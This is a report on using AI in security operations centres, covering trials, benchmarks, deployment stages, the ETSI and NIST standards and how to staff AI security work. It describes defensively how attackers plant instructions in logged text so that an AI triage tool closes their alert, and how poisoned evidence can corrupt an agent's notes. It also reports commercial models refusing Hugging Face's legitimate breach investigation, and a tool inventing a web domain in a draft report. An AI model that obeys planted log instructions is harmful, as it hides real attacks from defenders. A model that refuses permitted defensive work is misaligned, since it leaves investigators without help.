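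Other product studies also found benefits. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), people with Copilot were about 35% more accurate and 30% faster, although they were doing IT administration rather than SOC work. The Cloud Security Alliance reported that analysts using a product from the vendor Dropzone AI finished investigations 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. It is encouraging that these studies agree, but vendors have little reason to publish trials in which their products didn't help.

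### Fourteen months inside a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues evaluated a tool they had built themselves, though they had no product to sell. Two of them worked as analysts in the university's SOC for 14 months and designed an AI "Companion" to do the repetitive lookups and draft a report. Other analysts could use it during the last four months. It ran on the SOC's own hardware, so sensitive data stayed on the premises, and it had read-only access to the SOC's systems.

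Analysts trusted the Companion more to gather evidence than to interpret it. Of the 108 tickets they chose to run through it, 91% ended with a report that reused at least some of the Companion's text. But analysts agreed with its verdict on only 67% and kept its recommendation on 69%.

This was often because the analysts knew things that weren't in any log. The Companion labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. A bank might reasonably treat the same alert differently.

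Analysts hardly used the Companion at first, and it handled about 1% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks. Its early drafts reported lookup results correctly but only as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then made the tool attach a screenshot of each source, as analysts did in their own reports. Analysts could check a screenshot in seconds, and the language model could not fabricate one. In the final four weeks, the Companion handled 48% of tickets.

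The Companion could still invent details. In one draft it named a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the domain had come from.

The estimate that the Companion saved its three heaviest users 30–50% of their time is weak, because it relies on the analysts' own guesses about how long tickets took before. One of them guessed that routine tickets had taken eight minutes and complex ones 20 to 30, then took a median of 20.6 minutes per ticket with the Companion. No independent experts rechecked the tickets for the study, so nobody knows how many wrong verdicts the analysts accepted.

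### What practitioners report

Interviews outside the university suggest a similar division of labour. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 people from SOCs in 17 organisations, all of whom had used LLMs. They liked LLMs for repetitive jobs such as writing reports, but most rejected them for core decisions such as analysing an incident. SOC staff have traditionally complained about false alarms, but these practitioners worried more about missing attacks because colleagues relied too heavily on the AI. They still wanted to adopt it, partly because they felt competition left them little choice.

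Surveys show that security teams have found it easier to buy AI than to benefit much from it. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined SOC workflow. SANS sells training, so it has an interest in concluding that staff need more skills, but the gap between the two numbers is large.

The SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report covered roughly 200 SOCs. About 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and the other 71% said some value or none (The Hacker News, 2026). Because the 71% combines "some" with "none", it doesn't show that AI has failed in most SOCs. Research published by the security vendor Rapid7 found 97% positive sentiment about AI. Both results can be true, since people can like a technology that hasn't helped them much yet.

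### How well AI investigates in tests

Benchmarks can show what an AI system gets wrong, because the testers know the right answers. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a project by Meta and CrowdStrike, tested models with multiple-choice questions about records of what malware had done on a computer. The models got only 23–34% right, compared with 43–53% on questions about threat reports. The marking was strict, since a question could have several correct options and a model had to pick all of them and no others.

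*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to an analyst's work. It simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and had models search 57 tables of the company's logs to answer 589 questions. With partial credit for useful intermediate findings, GPT-4o scored 0.293 out of 1 and the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606. Developers have released stronger models since, so neither benchmark is a good guide to the models available to a SOC at the end of 2026.

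Small tests can be misleading too. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 100 alerts into real and false with 98% accuracy and raised no false alarms on the 50 harmless ones. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%, by the common rule of thumb that something that never happens in *n* trials may have a true rate of up to 3/*n*. On a second set, it caught four of the five real attacks, which is compatible with a true detection rate of anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

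The most informative test of why AI investigators miss attacks is *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026). It replayed four days of recorded network activity through a working SIEM and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, along with the ability to search the logs. All five common agent designs missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the simplest design did best.

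Much of the trouble came from searches that found nothing. When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Asking an agent to check its own work led to more errors. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent investigates, a second challenges its conclusion and a third decides. AIDA needs more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and it doesn't treat a search that finds nothing as proof that an alert is harmless. Using the same GPT-4.1 model, it missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and cost about $0.11 an alert.

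This result probably makes AIDA look better than it is. Two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A SOC that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts from other stages of the intrusion. It did better in a second, more varied scenario, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms, but 20 alerts is a small sample.

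AI can also look for attacks that the existing rules missed. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes a Microsoft agent that does this for tens of thousands of customers. Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. Those grades came from only 208 organisations, which may not be typical, and they don't account for attacks the agent missed.

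### What happens when real attacks are rare

In the main AIDA test, 18% of the alerts came from an attack. The share in a real SOC is usually far lower, so the same error rates would make a larger proportion of the alerts flagged as attacks false alarms.

Suppose that a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and 50 of them are real. An AI system flags 95% of the real ones, but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,950. It therefore flags 47.5 real alerts and 995 harmless ones on an average day, about 1,040 in total, and fewer than 5% of these are real. The share is:

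(0.95 × 50) / (0.95 × 50 + 0.10 × 9,950) = 4.6%

The table shows what happens if the system wrongly flags only 1% of harmless alerts.

| | 10% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts flagged per day | about 1,040 | 147 |
| Share of flagged alerts that are real | 4.6% | 32% |
| Analysts needed at 10 minutes an alert | 22 | 3 |
| Real alerts not flagged per day | 2.5 | 2.5 |
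| Real alerts not flagged per year | about 900 | about 900 |

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored SANS Institute paper, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts. The analyst numbers use the same method, which gives about 208 analysts for 10,000 alerts a day without AI.

Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% therefore saves a lot of work, but it doesn't reduce the number of missed attacks. If the system closes every alert it doesn't flag, it closes about 900 real alerts a year at either rate. A vendor could truthfully say that 99.97% of the alerts its system closed were harmless, but the figure would be 99.5% for a system that closed every alert automatically.

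Nine hundred missed alerts could mean fewer than 900 successful attacks, because one intruder can set off dozens of alerts and the SOC may need to catch only one. If each alert had an independent 5% chance of being missed, an attack that caused three alerts would escape completely about once in 8,000 times. But a system that misses one alert tends to miss similar ones. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, all five agent designs missed the same 26 attack alerts.

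Security teams also need to compare AI with what their SOC does now. Few companies employ 208 analysts, and Freitas and Gharib say Microsoft's internal data shows that organisations have up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them. A SOC that ignores half its alerts could well catch more attacks by letting AI close some of them, but one that examines nearly everything has a greater risk of missing attacks it would now catch.

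### What to have in place first

A SOC should start by testing the system on its own past alerts, since a bank can learn little from results on a university's tunnels or a benchmark's web errors. Past verdicts can be wrong, so two experienced analysts should recheck the cases, with a third settling disagreements. By the rule of thumb above, the system would have to catch 60 real alerts in a row to show that it probably misses fewer than 5%. Most SOCs don't have 60 varied real attacks on file and will need to add authorised simulated ones. Harmless alerts are easy to find, so the test should include more than 50 of them.

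The next test is a trial on live alerts. Analysts do their normal work and see the AI's verdict only after recording their own. If they see it earlier, their agreement is very weak evidence that the AI is right, as the planted errors in Microsoft's trial showed.

Somebody also has to decide what the AI may do without approval, and the best criterion is probably how easily the SOC can undo a mistake. Disconnecting one employee's laptop is annoying but quick to reverse, while disabling the account that runs payroll may take longer to undo. Closing an alert should also need approval, even though it changes nothing on the network.

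The tool should log each search, the raw results, and the version of the model and its instructions. Without this log, an analyst can't trace where an invented web domain came from. Staff also need the log to undo the tool's mistakes. If the AI has wrongly closed one alert, it has probably closed others like it, and staff need to be able to find and reopen all of them, reconnect any computers the tool disconnected, and go back to the tool's previous version.

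An AI that reads logs also reads text written by attackers. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) explains that an outsider can plant instructions in the text a browser uses to identify itself, in a failed login or in a request to look up a web address. The SIEM records this text and passes it to the model as part of an alert. For example, an intruder could change their browser's identifying text to say that this is an authorised test and the SOC should close the alert. An attacker can also submit a poisoned description to a public list of malicious addresses, which the tool may later consult.

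Read-only access doesn't solve this problem, because the intruder only needs the tool to return a verdict of "harmless". The attack may also be hard to spot in the final report. *StateFence* (2026) is about poisoned evidence that corrupts an agent's notes during an investigation, before the agent reaches a decision. The tool should therefore never accept a claim of authorisation from a log entry. Ordinary code can check the claim against the company's list of approved tests, and the SOC can plant a few such claims in the logs during the trial to see how the tool responds.

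Analysts must still be able to investigate without the AI. Crowley writes that the biggest AI risk in a SOC is "an analyst who trusts" a bad tool. The university gave the Companion only to experienced staff for this reason, but one of them soon said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Working some tickets by hand each week would keep analysts in practice and give the team fresh results to compare with the AI's.

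Finally, model fees are only part of the cost. At AIDA's $0.11 an alert, 10,000 alerts a day would cost about $400,000 a year. Microsoft's agent costs a median of $2.04 in model fees per investigation, but it examines selected incidents, each of which may combine many alerts. At 232 incidents a day, that would be roughly $170,000 a year. A budget should also include the licence, connecting the tool to each data source, analysts' time checking its work, and retesting whenever the vendor changes the model.

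### A staged plan

Crowley advises most SOCs to begin with an existing vendor tool that addresses a gap they have already documented, and to consider customising or building one later. They should measure their own performance before they start. The most common SOC metric, reported by 70% of respondents, is still the number of incidents handled, which can't show whether the AI is helping.

The thresholds below are suggestions. A hospital might want stricter ones, and a SOC that is ignoring half its alerts might accept looser ones.

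| Stage | What the AI may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Past cases | Judge old alerts, with no effect on live work | Catches all of at least 60 varied real or simulated attack alerts and flags no more than 1% of 3,000 harmless ones |
| 2. Trial run | Judge live alerts, with its verdicts hidden until analysts record theirs | Over eight weeks, misses no attack that analysts caught and obeys none of 20 planted instructions |
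| 3. Assistance | Look things up and draft reports | Median time per ticket, including checking, falls by at least 20%, and analysts catch as many simulated attacks as before |
| 4. Ranking | Reorder the queue, while people still review every alert they would have reviewed before | Real alerts reach an analyst sooner, and none waits longer than the SOC's existing limit |
| 5. Closing | Close one common type of alert at a time | Over three months, closes none of at least 60 simulated attacks of that type, and staff can reopen a day's closed alerts within an hour |
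| 6. Acting | Take named, reversible actions, at first with approval | Approval can end for an action after 100 correct recommendations in a row and a successful test of undoing it |

Even after a hundred correct recommendations in a row, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, so teams should stop requiring approval only for actions where that rate is tolerable. Many SOCs may sensibly stop at stage 3 or 4, where they get much of the help with routine lookups and people still make the decisions.

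Simulated attacks matter at stage 5 because random checks rarely catch a missed attack. In the earlier example, the AI closes nearly 9,000 alerts a day, of which two or three are real attacks. An analyst who rechecked 100 of them every day would find a real one about once in five weeks. Random checks are still useful for spotting sloppy reasoning, as long as the checker doesn't see the AI's verdict first. If the AI closes a real attack, it should lose permission to close that type of alert until someone finds out why.

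### Alerts caused by the company's own AI

Other departments' AI tools are already adding to the SOC's alert queue while it decides how to use AI itself. A programmer's coding agent may open a command line, read stored passwords, download packages and create a network tunnel for legitimate work, and an intruder does many of the same things.

The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) presents a security vendor's analysis of about 16.9 million SOC alerts, of which roughly 73,000, or 0.43%, were related to AI. The monthly number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% from February to June 2026. The vendor classified 94.1% of the 73,000 as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks.

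The growth rate is less alarming than it sounds. At 0.43% of alerts, a SOC that receives 10,000 a day would get 43 related to AI, many fewer than the false alarms in either version of the earlier example. That average understates the June level, though, and a company with many programmers will see more than most. The vendor also did the classifying, so someone else might classify some of the 94.1% differently.

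Switching off the rules that coding agents trigger would be a mistake, because an attacker can take over a coding agent, as happened in a case Mandiant investigated. A SOC can instead keep a list of which agents the company has approved, on which computers and for what work, and lower the priority only of alerts that match. The 5.8% also deserve attention because they include agents running with their permission checks turned off, which the SOC can fix before anyone exploits it.

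### When the model refuses to help

A SOC may also lose the use of its AI during a serious attack. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers.

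Willison considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software. The attackers had models with reduced safeguards, while the defenders' models had safeguards that blocked them from analysing the evidence. The complaint is fair, but one incident doesn't show how often this happens. Removing the safeguards for everyone would also help attackers. Removing them only for verified customers would be better, but a company can't count on getting approval during an attack.

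A SOC can prepare by sending its chosen model real exploit code and malware logs from old cases to see what it refuses. It can also keep an open model ready on its own hardware, which needn't be a huge one. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on a 300-alert subset, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, scoring 0.952 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B, nearly the same size, scored 0.098, so the backup needs testing as much as the main model does.

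The SOC should also check what its software does with an alert after the model refuses to analyse it. Microsoft's threat-hunting agent drops a possible new alert if the model repeatedly returns unusable output, which makes sense for a tool that adds alerts to the queue. A tool that closes alerts should instead send the case to a person, because safeguards are most likely to block the logs that contain a real attack.

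## One profession or two: standards, teams and training

Testing whether an AI tool follows false instructions in a log takes some knowledge of both security and AI. A company can train its security staff in AI, hire AI specialists or do both. Standards bodies have faced a similar choice, and so far they have mostly extended their existing rules to cover AI rather than write new ones.

### What the European standard asks for

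ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is useful for judging how much of AI security is new, because it covers an AI system's whole life from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, published a first version in April 2025 and adopted it as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to the UK government's code of practice and to guidelines from the NCSC and CISA. CISA regards AI as software, so a strong resemblance to older software standards is unsurprising.

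ETSI (2025) counted 13 principles and 72 items in the first version, and the current version has the same numbers. We can sort the items by whether they would have any purpose for a program that nobody had trained on data. By this test, 68 are ordinary security applied to AI and four are new. The four new items fall under the principles on design, documentation and testing, and the other ten principles contain only ordinary security.

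Two of the ordinary items are giving an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and publishing a policy on how to report vulnerabilities. Any experienced security manager will have dealt with both.

Two of the new items concern training data from the public web. Developers have to document where they got it, and ETSI says the record should include at least the source, such as each page's address, and the date of collection. Somebody may have poisoned a page, and developers usually discover this after training, if at all. With a record, they can check whether they trained their model on a reported page. Under another new item, developers should test whether users can work out a model's training data from its answers. The last concerns whether a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of the data that went into it.

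Even these items have older counterparts. Census offices, for example, have long had to stop people from working out individuals' answers from published tables. But a more generous reader could add about a dozen items to the new group, such as monitoring a model for gradual changes in behaviour. That would still leave more than three-quarters of the standard as ordinary security.

But the number of items is a poor guide to how hard they are. One of the 68 requires developers and operators to design AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks. It counts as ordinary because software makers have always had to plan for hostile input, but nobody knows how to meet this requirement fully for an LLM. ETSI more or less admits this elsewhere, warning that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems whatever controls people apply. A company could satisfy the other 71 items and still have an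 assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

ETSI defines AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. The count supports organising the work that way, but it doesn't show that an ordinary security engineer could do all of it.

### NIST's additions to its old guides

NIST has made the same choice. Its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) arranges its advice under the headings of NIST's general cybersecurity framework. It is for readers who already have a security programme, and it adds advice on what AI changes. NIST has written similar profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications, so in this respect it treats AI much like another industry.

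The draft received more than 1,400 comments, and NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) describes a disagreement over the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft used where AI made no difference. Encrypting a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), for instance, is no different from encrypting any other stored data. People consulted on the project had consistently told NIST not to create something new for AI. But some commenters objected that the phrase could hide what is different about LLMs, including prompt attacks and the theft of weights. NIST proposed to say instead that it had identified no AI-specific considerations, a more modest claim because somebody might still find one.

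NIST also considered labeling each item to show whether AI security differed minimally, significantly or substantially from traditional security. Such labels would have been close to an official answer on how new the field is. NIST preferred to leave out rankings, partly because "Today's AI priorities may be normal business practices in the near future."

The work has been slow, even though it builds on old documents. In Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), Victoria Pillitteri of NIST said in May that she expected a draft of the profile that summer. She also expected drafts of two "overlays", which adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI, with the one for agents due by early autumn. NIST has since renamed both projects to comply with the President's order on "superintelligence". In mid-November, its *Cyber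 SI Profile* page still gave the project's status as reviewing comments. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page, updated in October, listed a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents.

The US government has also created specialist bodies. NSA (2026) announced advice on managing AI incidents from its Super Intelligence Security Center, NIST's AI centre and other agencies. These specialists also work with ordinary security. NIST's AI centre is helping with the overlays to the general catalogue. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published after a workshop with more than 400 participants, listed an update to NIST's general incident response guide among the next tasks, along with possible new resources for companies that develop models.

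### Should hackers or AI researchers attack the model?

The most detailed argument for merging the two kinds of expertise concerns red teaming. Sinha and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teaming should be a branch of cyber red teaming. A cyber red team normally first agrees with its client on the target, the kind of attacker to imitate and the rules. It then scans the client's systems, looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them.

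They cite an earlier review, which several of them led, of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, while none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported planning with a client, scanning, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting conventional software.

These figures describe what people publish, which may differ from what they do. A consultant who agrees the rules with a new client every week has little reason to write a paper about it. Every paper on AI red teaming described an attack on an AI component, but that is presumably why the reviewers put it in that group. The missing stages are better evidence of a gap. A team that skips them could miss problems like the faulty software around WildGuard at DEF CON. The gap on the cyber side has started to close, since Mandiant's testers now attack clients'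 AI assistants.

Sinha and colleagues' best argument is that attackers will take the easiest route through a system, whether or not it involves AI. They also point out that cyber red teams already have shared tools, rules of engagement and customs for reporting flaws, which AI red teams would otherwise have to invent. In one case, researchers told OpenAI how to extract training data from a model, and OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Routinely sharing such reports might have prevented this.

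The merger would require cyber teams to change too. A model can respond differently to the same attack each time, so they would need tests that allow for randomness. They would also need ways to report weaknesses that nobody can patch. Some tests would require outside experts, such as a virologist to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon. Teams might also have to look after testers who spend their days reading disturbing material.

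People on the other side argue that AI differs in kind from other software. They want separate centres to coordinate reports of AI flaws and separate bug bounties with their own rules. They fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young, fast-changing field. The CVE catalogue's trouble with model flaws suggests that this fear is reasonable. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI systems differ in kind from software, their vulnerabilities don't. This is hard to reconcile with their own discussion of AI flaws that have no known fix and failures that nobody can explain. Their point that attackers take the easiest route is a better reply, because it holds however different the flaws are.

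Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives a more precise reason for keeping some of the work separate. Security protects a system from its surroundings, while safety protects the surroundings from the system. Security teams start by imagining an attacker, so their methods are a poor way to find out whether a hiring model discriminates when nobody is attacking it. This is a good argument for giving such questions to safety specialists, but a weaker one against merging teams that look for ways to steal data through an agent.

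### Which skills each layer needs

*Securing the AI Agent*, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, suggests that "AI security skills" is too broad a category. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, divide an AI system into four layers and argue that each needs its own kind of test:

| Layer | Example of a flaw | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A model server that anyone can use without logging in | Compare the software with a list of known flaws |
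| Tools | A tool's description contains instructions that mislead the model | Have an LLM examine the code and descriptions |
| Agent behaviour | An agent reveals credentials when asked cleverly | Attack it through conversation |
| Model | A model answers a harmful request written in code | Try many variations and measure how often they work |

A security engineer could learn the infrastructure tests quickly. One difficulty is that llama.cpp, a program for running models, uses version numbers like "b7824", which can confuse scanners built for numbers like "2.3.1", but fixing this takes no knowledge of machine learning. Testing the model itself is closer to running an experiment, and people who have never done research could easily trust a bad result. Yang and colleagues put all four kinds of test into one free tool, so tests that require different skills don't need separate tools.

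Schulhoff thinks a company's expert should probably be an AI researcher. A researcher is more likely to know that a fix that stops one attack may fail against a reworded version, and less likely to believe a vendor who promises otherwise. However, much of Schulhoff's practical advice describes everyday work for a security engineer. It is probably easier to teach that engineer to distrust a model than to teach a researcher how a bank manages access to its systems. A researcher is more useful at a company that trains its own models, because they can also try to make the model more resistant to attacks.

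### Is this 1997 again?

Asked whether AI security is really a new field, Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, answers, "I don't know, and neither does anyone else." Writing at robtlee73, he compares it with computer security in about 1997. He recalls that when the internet became commercial, cybersecurity wasn't a career, and there were only system administrators, who sometimes learned that somebody had hacked their network. Companies didn't widely appoint chief information security officers until the mid-2000s, and the US military set up Cyber Command in 2009. Lee puts the lag between a new technology and a workforce to protect it at 15 to 20 years, and says there won't be that much time with AI.

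The comparison is a good reason not to assume that today's job titles will last. But the administrators of 1997 had no large security profession to take over the new work, whereas most big companies already had security chiefs, budgets and staff when AI arrived. Lee also chose a technology that produced a profession, and many other technologies haven't.

Cloud computing is a more recent precedent. Companies that moved to the cloud had to protect rented computers they couldn't physically access and work out which security tasks belonged to the provider. NIST published guidelines for public clouds in 2011, and a specialist certificate followed in 2015. Companies hired cloud security engineers, but these engineers generally joined existing security departments and used familiar ideas such as access control and logging. Sinha and colleagues also cite the cloud as something that cyber red teams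 successfully absorbed, though they don't measure how well or how quickly.

AI security shares several of these features, since most companies rent their models and can't repair them. The flaws themselves are less similar. Many cloud breaches come from a wrong setting, such as a storage folder left open to the public, which an engineer can correct and check. No setting verifiably stops prompt injection. Cloud security is therefore evidence that a new technology can need new specialists without needing a separate profession, but not that those specialists will be able to fix what they find.

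Lee suggests that AI security and traditional cybersecurity might become as different as cardiology and radiology. His own analogy fits this outcome, because cardiologists and radiologists can't do each other's jobs, but they all went to medical school first and work in the same hospitals.

### Jobs, certificates and skills

Much of the career advice on AI security comes from people and companies that sell courses, including SANS and Schulhoff. SecurityInfoWatch's *4 AI Security Lessons From the Front Lines of Cybersecurity* reports a panel's view that AI security is an extension of cybersecurity and shouldn't become a separate discipline. Max Robertson, who wrote the article, designs AI security courses for the training company TryHackMe, whose co-founder was on the panel. A training company can profit whether or not AI security becomes a separate discipline, by selling either a new qualification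 to new specialists or a top-up course to existing staff.

Neither Lee nor Robertson gives figures for vacancies or pay, or evidence that people with a certificate secure AI systems any better, so their articles offer engineers little help in judging whether a certificate is worth the money. Academic researchers have less to sell, but the survey by Grosse and colleagues dates from 2022, before most companies had an LLM to protect, so it is a poor guide to what employers need in 2026.

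People's achievements are probably better evidence than their qualifications. A think-tank researcher and a security engineer both did well at DEF CON in 2024, which suggests that neither background is essential, though two people are too few to be sure.

ETSI requires organisations to include AI in their security training and to tailor it to each person's job. It also recommends independent testers with skills relevant to the system, but it names no certificate that would prove they have them. An employer could find out more from a practical exercise. It could give each candidate an afternoon with a small agent that reads and sends email, and ask them to:

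- list what a stranger could make the agent do by emailing it;
- remove as many of its permissions as possible without stopping its normal work;
- get past a filter that already blocks the best-known attacks;
- report how often their attack worked and how many times they tried it.

Security engineers will probably do better at the first two tasks and AI researchers at the others. A candidate who does well at only half of them may still be worth hiring, and the employer will know what training to offer.

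### Three ways to staff the work

The right arrangement depends mainly on whether a company can change its models and on what its AI systems are able to do.

| Arrangement | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A separate team of AI security specialists | Companies that train or heavily modify models, or run many powerful agents | It studies the models while attackers come in through ordinary software |
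| Existing security staff with AI training | Companies that mostly buy AI features with little access to data or tools | Staff trust a vendor's test because they can't design a better one |
| A few specialists within existing security teams | Companies that build their own agents on rented models | One or two people become a bottleneck, or leave |

A separate team makes the most sense where its findings can be used to improve the model. Google's researchers were able to make Gmail's file-type model harder to fool because Google had built it. A retailer that rents a chatbot can't retrain it, so a separate team there would mostly report its findings to the chatbot's developer. A separate team might still be worthwhile at a large bank with hundreds of AI agents, if it also includes people who know the bank's ordinary systems.

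Training existing staff is enough for many smaller companies, particularly if they bring in an outside tester before giving an AI system new powers. They still need somebody who understands what suppliers tell them. ETSI requires developers to tell the companies that deploy their systems about threats the developers can't resolve, so that those companies can plan for them. Such a warning is useless if it goes to a purchasing department where nobody knows it means, for example, that an AI assistant shouldn't have access to payroll.

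Companies between these extremes usually do best by placing a few specialists in existing teams. The specialists can join the people who already review new software, so that they see an agent's design before anyone builds it. They can also teach colleagues to handle routine cases.

A rough calculation can show how many specialists to hire. Suppose that each new AI application takes a specialist five days before launch and two days in each of the next four quarters, or 13 days. If the specialist works 220 days a year and spends half of them on reviews, they can take on about eight new applications a year. A company that launches two a year would need only 26 days, so it should probably hire a consultant. A company that launches 30 would need 390 days, or between three and four specialists.

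The estimate depends on the kind of application. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours might need one day, while an agent that pays suppliers could need a month. A company that concludes it needs one specialist should also train a second person in the essential parts of the job, because the specialist will sometimes be on holiday when an agent goes wrong.
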